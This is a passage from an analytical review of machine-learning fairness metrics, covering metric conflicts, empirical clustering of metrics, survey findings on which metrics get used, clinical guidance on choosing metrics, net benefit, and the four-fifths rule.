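The argument does not hold in every case. Benítez-Peña and colleagues say that achieving independence "necessarily" requires using the sensitive attribute. But in Garg and colleagues' example, a single threshold of 0.49 selects 60% of each group without using it, even though the groups' scores differ. The argument also depends on treating two people with the same prediction as identical. A model can give very different records the same score, and the Lipschitz condition allows different decisions for such records. The conflict does arise when two people from different groups have the same record and the similarity measure ignores group, because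 separate thresholds can then accept one and reject the other.

Benítez-Peña and colleagues also say that individual fairness can reduce group disparities in some cases, such as when the disparities come mainly from inconsistent treatment of similar people, or when the groups occupy well-separated regions of the data. The first case makes sense, but the second seems backwards. If nobody in group A resembles anybody in group B, requiring similar people to be treated similarly does little to limit the gap between the groups.

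The philosophical reply, associated with Reuben Binns, is that the conflict depends on the assumptions behind each metric. As Benítez-Peña and colleagues summarize this view, the conflict may come from applying metrics to data shaped by social inequality rather than from irreconcilable principles. Alves and colleagues describe two "worldviews", proposed by Friedler and colleagues, that help explain this. In one, the recorded data represent people accurately. In the other, the groups don't inherently differ, which suggests that differences in the data come from how society treats or measures people.

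An employer who trusts the test scores can treat two applicants with the same score as similar, and has less reason to demand equal selection rates. An employer who believes the test underrates group B has a reason to equalize the rates, but should also treat a group B applicant as similar to a group A applicant with a slightly higher score. Either employer can apply both group and individual fairness without much conflict. Reconciling them is still difficult for someone who doesn't know how far to trust the scores, or who uses a group metric based on one assumption and a similarity measure based on the other.

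### Thirty metrics in ten clusters

Duplication is easier to test, because a researcher can calculate many metrics on the same models and see which ones vary together. Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues did this in *Fair Enough: Searching for Sufficient Measures of Fairness* (a different work from Han and colleagues' *Fair Enough*). They used 30 metrics from IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit, 26 for a model's predictions and four for a dataset.

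They used seven datasets, including Adult, COMPAS and German credit. For each of 25 different splits of each dataset, they trained an ordinary logistic regression and two models designed to reduce bias. They then grouped the metrics by rank correlation, ignoring its sign. The 26 prediction metrics formed seven clusters.

| Metrics in the cluster | Closest condition in the surveys |
|---|---|
| Gaps in true positive, false positive and false negative rates; ratios of the last two; average odds difference; statistical parity difference; disparate impact ratio | Separation and independence |
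| Difference and ratio of false omission rates (share of rejected people who are qualified) and of overall error rates | Sufficiency and equal accuracy |
| Difference and ratio of false discovery rates (share of selected people who are unqualified) | Sufficiency |
| Average absolute odds difference; increase in differential fairness from data to model | Separation and intersectional fairness |
| Generalized entropy index; Theil index; coefficient of variation | Individual fairness |
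| Six versions of these indices that compare groups | Group fairness |
| Overall selection rate | None |

The four dataset metrics formed three more clusters, with only the difference and ratio of positive outcomes grouped together.

The clusters only partly match the families in the surveys. Hort and colleagues put statistical parity and equal opportunity in different families, but they fall into one cluster here. The metrics closest to predictive parity form a separate cluster, which fits the distinction between separation and sufficiency.

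Two metrics can rise and fall together and still give opposite results about whether a model is fair. A selection gap comes partly from gaps in error rates and partly from the difference in base rates. Within one dataset, the base rates hardly change from one split to the next, so the selection gap mostly rises and falls with the gaps in error rates. Yet the screening model has a selection gap of 18 points and no gap in error rates. Majumder and colleagues advise testing one metric per cluster, which would let an auditor choose either result.

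Clustering also can't correct for arbitrary cutoffs. The toolkit calculates the coefficient of variation as twice the square root of the generalized entropy index, so the two always rank models identically. Majumder and colleagues counted a value above 0.1 as unfair for both metrics, and five of the seven datasets came out fair by one and unfair by the other. They also report that the German credit model was fair by the gap in true positive rates but unfair by the gap in false negative rates. This must be an error, because the two gaps differ only in sign.

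Majumder and colleagues argue that formulas don't reliably show which metrics behave alike, so researchers should rely on data. One of their examples depends on the claim that the true positive rate is one minus the false positive rate, but it is one minus the false negative rate. They could have identified several of the duplicate metrics by algebra alone.

The experiment also shows the conflict between error rates and predictive values in real data. The table gives the size, in percentage points, of the median gaps between the COMPAS defendants the study labels privileged and the other defendants. It lists these gaps before and after "reweighing", a method that gives some training records more weight than others.

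| Gap | Ordinary model | After reweighing |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 27.3 | 0.4 |
| False positive rate | 18.6 | 1.4 |
| False discovery rate | 4.0 | 13.8 |

The error rates became almost equal, while the gap in false discovery rates more than tripled, as Chouldechova's identity would lead one to expect.

### Metrics that barely responded

Majumder and colleagues also measured how much each metric varied across the 25 splits. The entropy-based indices, both those that cover individuals and those that compare groups, varied so little that the team thinks researchers can ignore them.

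For the between-group indices, this result depends largely on scale. In the COMPAS data, one index had a median of 0.002 and an interquartile range of the same size. The disparate impact ratio had a median of 0.43 and an interquartile range of 0.07, which is larger but much smaller relative to its median. With a cutoff of 0.1, almost any model counts as fair on an index this small, and this happened with four of the six between-group indices for all seven datasets.

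The individual fairness indices barely changed even when the groups' treatment changed greatly. After reweighing, the disparate impact ratio for COMPAS rose from 0.43 to 0.89, while the generalized entropy index fell only from 0.193 to 0.189. Because the index includes inequality within groups, it can stay high after the gaps between groups close. Few other measures in the study can show inequality within groups, which is a reason not to ignore the index.

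The clusters may not hold for other models or metrics. Majumder and colleagues acknowledge that they used mainly logistic regression, one clustering method and a small set of datasets. Two of their three models were also trained to reduce bias, which could make several group metrics improve together. The 30 metrics include no calibration test, causal metric or Lipschitz condition, so the study can't show whether any of these duplicates the rest.

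## Which metrics are used, and how do the surveys advise choosing?

Researchers can choose from more than a hundred fairness metrics, but most rely on the same few. Hort and colleagues counted 109 metrics in 324 papers that tested methods for reducing bias. The average paper used two metrics, and 45% used only one.

| Metric | Papers | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | 136 | 42% |
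| Equal opportunity | 91 | 28% |
| Disparate impact ratio or p-rule | 60 | 19% |
| Equalized odds | 51 | 16% |
| Difference in false positive rates | 38 | 12% |
| Difference in accuracy | 29 | 9% |
| Causal discrimination | 7 | 2% |
| Consistency or inconsistency | 5 | 2% |
| Counterfactual fairness | 4 | 1% |

The six most common metrics all compare groups, and a researcher can calculate them from one confusion matrix per group. This is easy with the usual test datasets, Adult census (used in 77% of the papers) and COMPAS (51%), because both record an outcome for every person. Lenders have no outcomes for the applicants they reject, so equal opportunity's popularity in research doesn't mean it is practical elsewhere.

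Reporting only one metric can also hide that improving it made another worse. In the COMPAS experiment by Majumder and colleagues, someone who measured only equal opportunity would have reported a success and missed the wider gap in false discovery rates.

### Software engineering and medicine

The counts by Hort and colleagues stop in July 2022, but a newer software engineering review, *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025), found similar patterns of metric use across 95 studies. The average odds difference and related metrics appeared in 26 of them, statistical parity in 25, equal opportunity in 24, the disparate impact ratio in 13 and counterfactual fairness in two.

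The leading metric is a poor choice to use alone, because the two signed gaps in the usual average odds difference can cancel out.

Individual fairness was more common in Nepomuceno and Petrillo's review than in the papers reviewed by Hort and colleagues. It featured in 36 of the 95 studies, but they measured it in many different ways. Only eight studies proposed a new metric. Nepomuceno and Petrillo suggest that this could mean either that the field needs more metrics or that it already has enough. For individual fairness, the lack of any common measure makes the second explanation less likely. The review searched only Scopus and required the words "software" and "fairness", so it probably missed relevant work that describes itself as machine learning.

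Medical researchers favour different metrics from those in the papers reviewed by Hort and colleagues, where statistical parity was the most popular. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) covers 467 papers, of which 435 used group fairness and only 20 used individual fairness. Of the 435, 346 compared how well a model performed for each group, and 134 compared how often it gave each group positive predictions, the category that includes statistical parity.

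Only 14 of the 435 papers considered calibration. This is a serious omission because doctors often act on the predicted probability itself. Matos and colleagues give the example of heart disease, where clinical guidelines set the threshold for intermediate risk at 7.5% and for high risk at 20%. If a model overestimates the risk for one group, more people in that group will receive treatment they don't need, even if the model ranks patients correctly.

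### What practitioners measure

Developers may use fairness metrics even less than researchers do. For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners who between them had worked in 23 countries. Three described explicit fairness metrics, 11 relied on ordinary performance measures such as accuracy, and 12 did little or no fairness evaluation.

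One participant considered a model for Covid-19 data fair if its accuracy was above 80%. Overall accuracy can't establish fairness, because it can be high even when the model is much less accurate for one group. If a model is right about 90% of 900 people in one group and 30% of 100 people in another, its overall accuracy is 84%.

Sixteen participants left fairness out when they weighed performance, usability and deadlines. One called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake", and another said it would lose priority unless someone made it a product requirement. The sample is too small to estimate how common these practices are in the industry. The interviewers also had to explain fairness to at least one participant who had never heard of the concept, so some answers may reflect the interview more than the participant's usual work.

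### Three questions for choosing a metric

The most detailed advice comes from Matos and colleagues, whose review of clinical prediction models covers 63 metrics. Of these, 61 compare groups, 48 compare predictions with recorded outcomes, and 33 depend on a threshold. Only one measures clinical utility, meaning whether decisions based on the model do more good than harm. Matos and colleagues suspect researchers favour metrics that are easy to calculate.

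Their decision diagram has three steps.

1. The user decides whether the recorded outcomes are an acceptable standard. If they are, the user compares the model's performance across groups, and if not, only its predictions.
2. The user chooses between estimated probabilities and yes-or-no decisions.
3. A user who is comparing performance chooses which aspect of it to compare. For probabilities, the options are calibration, discrimination (how well the model separates people with and without the condition) and overall performance. For decisions, they are single rates such as the true positive rate, summaries such as accuracy, and clinical utility.

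For the first step, Matos and colleagues use the example of a well-known American model that predicted patients' future health needs. Its developers used the cost of care as the outcome, but Black patients had had less access to care, so their costs understated their needs. Matos and colleagues suggest that a metric that ignored the recorded costs might have revealed the problem earlier. It might not have, because if Black patients were sicker on average, the model could have selected both groups at the same rate and still overlooked many Black patients who needed help. Comparing the model's predictions with a better record of health would have been a more direct test.

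Matos and colleagues' example of trustworthy outcomes is a model that helps decide which men should have a prostate biopsy. A biopsy reliably shows whether a man has cancer and how aggressive it is, so comparing the model's performance across groups makes sense. But biopsy results can't show whether some groups have less access to follow-up tests, so they recommend also comparing positive predictions among men with similar risk factors. The example shows that both branches of the first step can be followed together.

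### Verdicts on the metrics

Matos and colleagues give only three of the 63 metrics their highest grade, "recommended if". The table shows their verdicts on these three and other well-known metrics.

| Metric | Verdict | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Equal AUROC | Recommended if | The auditor also checks calibration |
| Conditional statistical parity | Recommended if | The legitimate factor and the sensitive attribute are not expected to interact |
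| Subgroup net benefit | Recommended if | There is a clear clinical purpose |
| Statistical parity, disparate impact ratio | Use with caution | Positive rates must be relevant, risk must not differ between groups, and the threshold must be appropriate |
| Equal opportunity, equal false positive rates | Use with caution | The auditor should report both, and the threshold may be arbitrary |
| Predictive parity, equal negative predictive values | Use with caution | The auditor should report both, and the threshold may be arbitrary |
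| Calibration | Use with caution | Each group needs a calibration plot, and the auditor should add a discrimination metric |
| Balance for either class | Use with caution | Researchers have not tested it enough on clinical models |
| Equalized odds, average odds difference | Inadvisable | It is unclear how to combine the two rates |
| Overall accuracy equality | Inadvisable | A flawed model can score higher than a sound one |
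| Treatment equality | Inadvisable | Its purpose and implications are unclear |
| Differential fairness | Inadvisable | Researchers have not tested it enough in health care |

AUROC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen person with a positive outcome a higher score than a randomly chosen person with a negative one, counting ties as half. The screening model has an AUROC of 0.80 in both groups, but among applicants who score 0.8, 80% of those in group A are qualified, compared with 50% of those in group B. Comparing AUROC would not reveal this difference, so Matos and colleagues also want a calibration check.

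They object to accuracy because a model with wrong probabilities can score higher than one with correct probabilities. Suppose every patient in a group has a 30% risk of cancer, and doctors offer a biopsy when the risk is above 20%. A model that correctly estimates 30% flags everyone and is right 30% of the time. A model that wrongly estimates 10% flags nobody, so it finds no cancers but is right 70% of the time.

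Matos and colleagues advise against equalized odds mainly because there is no agreed way to combine its true positive and false positive rates into one figure, and a combined figure is hard to interpret. This is a strong objection, since averaging the signed gaps in the two rates gives the coin-tossing model a score of 0, while taking the larger absolute gap gives it 0.5. They also object that the name is misleading and that equalized odds conflicts with predictive parity when base rates differ.

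The last objection applies equally to the alternative they allow, which is to use equal opportunity and equal false positive rates as long as the auditor reports both. A model that satisfies both satisfies equalized odds by definition. Their advice therefore makes sense as a warning against reporting a single combined number, but not as an objection to equalized odds itself.

Matos and colleagues found too little testing of differential fairness in health care to support its use on real patients, though they do not fault the formula. They are more lenient with subgroup net benefit, which comes from a preprint, but say it also needs further evaluation. The other intersectional metric they found, designed for time-to-event outcomes, gets the same low grade as differential fairness. They therefore recommend no dedicated metric for intersectional analysis, although they want more of it.

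Some headings in the published table of verdicts are wrong. They label error rates, accuracy and net benefit "performance-independent", although all of these compare predictions with outcomes. The paper's text classifies them correctly.

### Net benefit

Net benefit adds up a model's correct positive predictions and subtracts its false positives, after giving the false positives a weight:

Net benefit = TPR × base rate − FPR × (1 − base rate) × w

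The weight w is the odds at the threshold, which reflects how the user values the two kinds of mistake. If an employer thinks an applicant is worth selecting at a 20% chance of being qualified, w is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. This employer would accept up to four unqualified people for each qualified one. For the screening model:

Group A: 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375

Group B: 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.12

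Net benefit is normally lower in a group with a lower base rate, because there are fewer qualified people to find. Even a perfect model would have a net benefit of only 0.20 in group B, compared with 0.50 in group A. A net benefit three times as high in group A therefore does not necessarily mean that the model works three times as well for that group.

It is better to compare the model with what would happen without it. Selecting nobody always has a net benefit of zero. The table compares the model with selecting everyone, at two thresholds. The model makes the same decisions at both thresholds, and only the weight changes.

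| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Model, 20% threshold | 0.375 | 0.12 |
| Select everyone, 20% threshold | 0.375 | 0 |
| Model, 50% threshold | 0.30 | 0 |
| Select everyone, 50% threshold | 0 | −0.60 |

At the 20% threshold, the model adds 0.12 for group B but nothing for group A, where one in five rejected applicants is qualified and an employer therefore gains nothing by rejecting them. At the 50% threshold, it adds 0.30 for group A but nothing for group B, where half of the selected applicants are qualified and an employer therefore gains nothing by selecting them.

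Net benefit can therefore show which group gains from a model, but only if the auditor includes the alternatives and can defend the threshold. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues, who defined the subgroup version, applied it to models that predict type 2 diabetes in 477,558 people in Britain. They used a threshold of 15%, taken from a risk score already in clinical use. Including ethnicity in the model improved net benefit for Asian and black patients, but the model could still fail a test that changes only the recorded ethnicity.

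### Equal performance or a minimum for every group?

Matos and colleagues prefer acceptable performance for every group to parity pursued regardless of the harm it does. Suppose a model detects 90% of cancers in one group and 75% in another. A hospital could close the gap by lowering the first group's detection rate to 75%. Every metric based on the gap would improve, but more patients would have undetected cancer. Under a minimum standard, this change would not count as an improvement, because the second group's detection rate would still be 75%.

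The size of a gap is also a poor guide to its consequences. Matos and colleagues compare AUROC values of 0.90 and 0.80 with values of 0.70 and 0.60. The difference is 0.10 in both cases, but a model with an AUROC of 0.60 is not much better than guessing, which gives 0.50. Setting a minimum AUROC would distinguish between the two cases.

The main counterargument is that a group can be above the minimum and still do much worse than others. Matos and colleagues accept that a model that helps everyone may still be a problem if one group benefits less. The difference can also grow, and a group that starts just above the minimum may be the first to fall below it. Davis and colleagues tracked the performance over ten years of models that predicted complications after surgery on American veterans. The pneumonia model's accuracy fell more for black patients than for white patients, so the gap widened.

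Which standard is better depends partly on whether the groups compete for something. A hospital can improve an X-ray model for one group without taking anything from another, but a donated liver can go to only one patient. Liu and colleagues describe how a widely used score for liver disease underestimates kidney problems in women because it interprets creatinine, a waste product in the blood, the same way for both sexes. This lowers women's chances of a transplant. The score could meet a minimum standard of accuracy for both sexes and still put women too far down the waiting list, so an auditor needs to compare the groups for decisions like this.

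Setting a minimum also requires choosing a number, and Matos and colleagues don't propose one. They mention worst-group recall, the lowest true positive rate among the groups, which an auditor could compare with a minimum. They warn that this metric is sensitive to small groups and may lead to "levelling down", where a developer makes some people worse off to achieve equality. The second warning is misplaced, because making the model worse for the better-off group can't raise the lowest rate. It can reduce the maximum difference in recall, which Matos and colleagues discuss in the same entry.

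### Other guides to choosing

*A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide* (Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues, 2024) includes a flowchart with 12 criteria for choosing a metric. These include whether base rates are equal, whether the threshold is fixed, whether equal selection is required, and whether false positives or false negatives matter more. For example, someone filtering social media posts may want to avoid removing acceptable ones, and would compare measures related to false positives. Someone screening for a deadly disease would compare measures related to false negatives.

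When the data may be biased, Barr and colleagues prefer group metrics because these compare predictions with actual outcomes, but Matos and colleagues advise against relying on those outcomes. Matos and colleagues are right, because a model that copies unfair records makes no errors when measured against them and so has equal error rates across groups. Barr and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their flowchart may not detect unfairness in the data.

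They also advise against metrics based on the confusion matrix when base rates differ. They use an example from Grant in which 90% of professional thieves reoffend, compared with 10% of amateurs. Group 1 has 100 professionals and 10 amateurs, while group 2 has 10 professionals and 100 amateurs. If a model labels every professional high risk and every amateur low risk, the false positive rate is 53% in group 1 and 1% in group 2, and the false negative rates are 1% and 53% respectively. The model treats each kind of thief the same way in both groups, so the gap comes entirely from the different mix of professionals and amateurs.

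The example is a good reason to investigate a gap in error rates before blaming the model. But Barr and colleagues go too far in saying that no model with any accuracy could equalise the rates here. A court could label as high risk a random 66% of the professionals in group 1, and all the professionals and a random 34% of the amateurs in group 2. The true positive rate would then be about 65% and the false positive rate about 35% in both groups. Accuracy would fall from 90% to 65%, and similar people would receive different labels, so few courts would want to do this.

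They suggest using metrics based on scores instead, but only some of these work. If professionals score 0.9 and amateurs 0.1, the score is calibrated in both groups and AUROC is 0.73 in both. However, the average score of those who reoffend is 0.89 in group 1 and 0.48 in group 2. The flowchart can lead to any of these three metrics, and the average score fails for the same reason as the error rates.

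An auditor of a model that predicts amounts can use fairness through awareness, or can compare the average or the whole distribution of predicted amounts between groups. Barr and colleagues wrongly state that fairness through awareness is the only suitable measure for these models.

Hort and colleagues give researchers the simpler advice to report at least two fairness metrics of different types, along with a performance measure such as accuracy. Following this advice would have improved almost half of the papers they reviewed, but both metrics could still be unsuitable. Barr and colleagues make a similar objection to Anahideh and colleagues' method, which uses correlations between metrics to pick a varied set. Correlations show which metrics behave alike, but give no reason to use any of them.

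All these guides also depend on the auditor choosing the right groups. Barr and colleagues cite a review of bias studies, nearly all of which began with groups already known to face discrimination. The one exception, by Watkins, searched the data for groups and found that a model disadvantaged a cluster of people later described as "workers". An auditor who had started with race and sex would probably have missed this cluster.

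### Who takes part in the choice?

Affected people can contribute information that a flowchart doesn't contain. For example, a biopsy threshold of 20% implies accepting four unnecessary biopsies to find one cancer, while a threshold of 10% implies accepting nine. Patients have a direct interest in that number, which also determines the weight in the net benefit formula. Matos and colleagues suggest that patients, health professionals and policymakers could agree on what makes two people similar for individual fairness.

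The studies that the reviews cover show little sign of this. Liu and colleagues found that clinicians took part in 33 of their 467 studies. They assessed a model's output in 16, joined experiments on decision support in 12, and gave feedback to improve the system in five. These are mostly ways of testing a model after someone else has decided what fairness means, and the counts don't include patients. Hort and colleagues mention one metric based on users' opinions, which measures whether people think it is fair for a model to use a particular feature.

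Ten of the 26 practitioners interviewed said that stakeholders or experts helped to set fairness requirements. The people who then interpreted the requirements were mainly technical and subject experts, other project teams and managers. Asking experts can improve a metric, but it doesn't reveal which mistakes the people affected consider worst.

### The four-fifths rule and the law

Legal rules leave much of the choice of metric open. Barr and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act defines neither bias nor fairness. For high-risk systems, it requires technical documentation and instructions for use that cover performance for the specific people or groups the system is meant for. This supports reporting results separately for each group, but doesn't specify which results to report or how large a gap is acceptable. Barr and colleagues look for that detail in technical standards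 such as ISO/IEC TR 24027, an international report on bias in AI systems.

In the United States, they found only scattered state and local laws on AI after President Trump removed the obligations in President Biden's executive order. New York City's rules for auditing hiring software, for example, set detailed audit requirements but do not define bias.

The best-known numerical test is the four-fifths rule, also called the 80 percent rule. It applies to the ratio of two acceptance probabilities, but Barr and colleagues describe it as a 20% limit on the difference between them.

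Even the correct version can't establish whether discrimination has occurred. An employer that selects five of ten men and three of ten women has a ratio of 0.60 and fails, but selecting one more woman would raise the ratio to the 0.80 needed to pass. An employer that selects 500 of 1,000 men and 420 of 1,000 women has a ratio of 0.84 and passes, although a gap that large would almost never arise by chance.

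The rule also applies regardless of the reason for a gap. Matos and colleagues consider conditional statistical parity closer to European non-discrimination law, because it allows for legitimate differences between people. The screening model fails the four-fifths rule but satisfies conditional statistical parity if the licence counts as a legitimate factor. An employer who relied on that result would still have to show that the job requires the licence.
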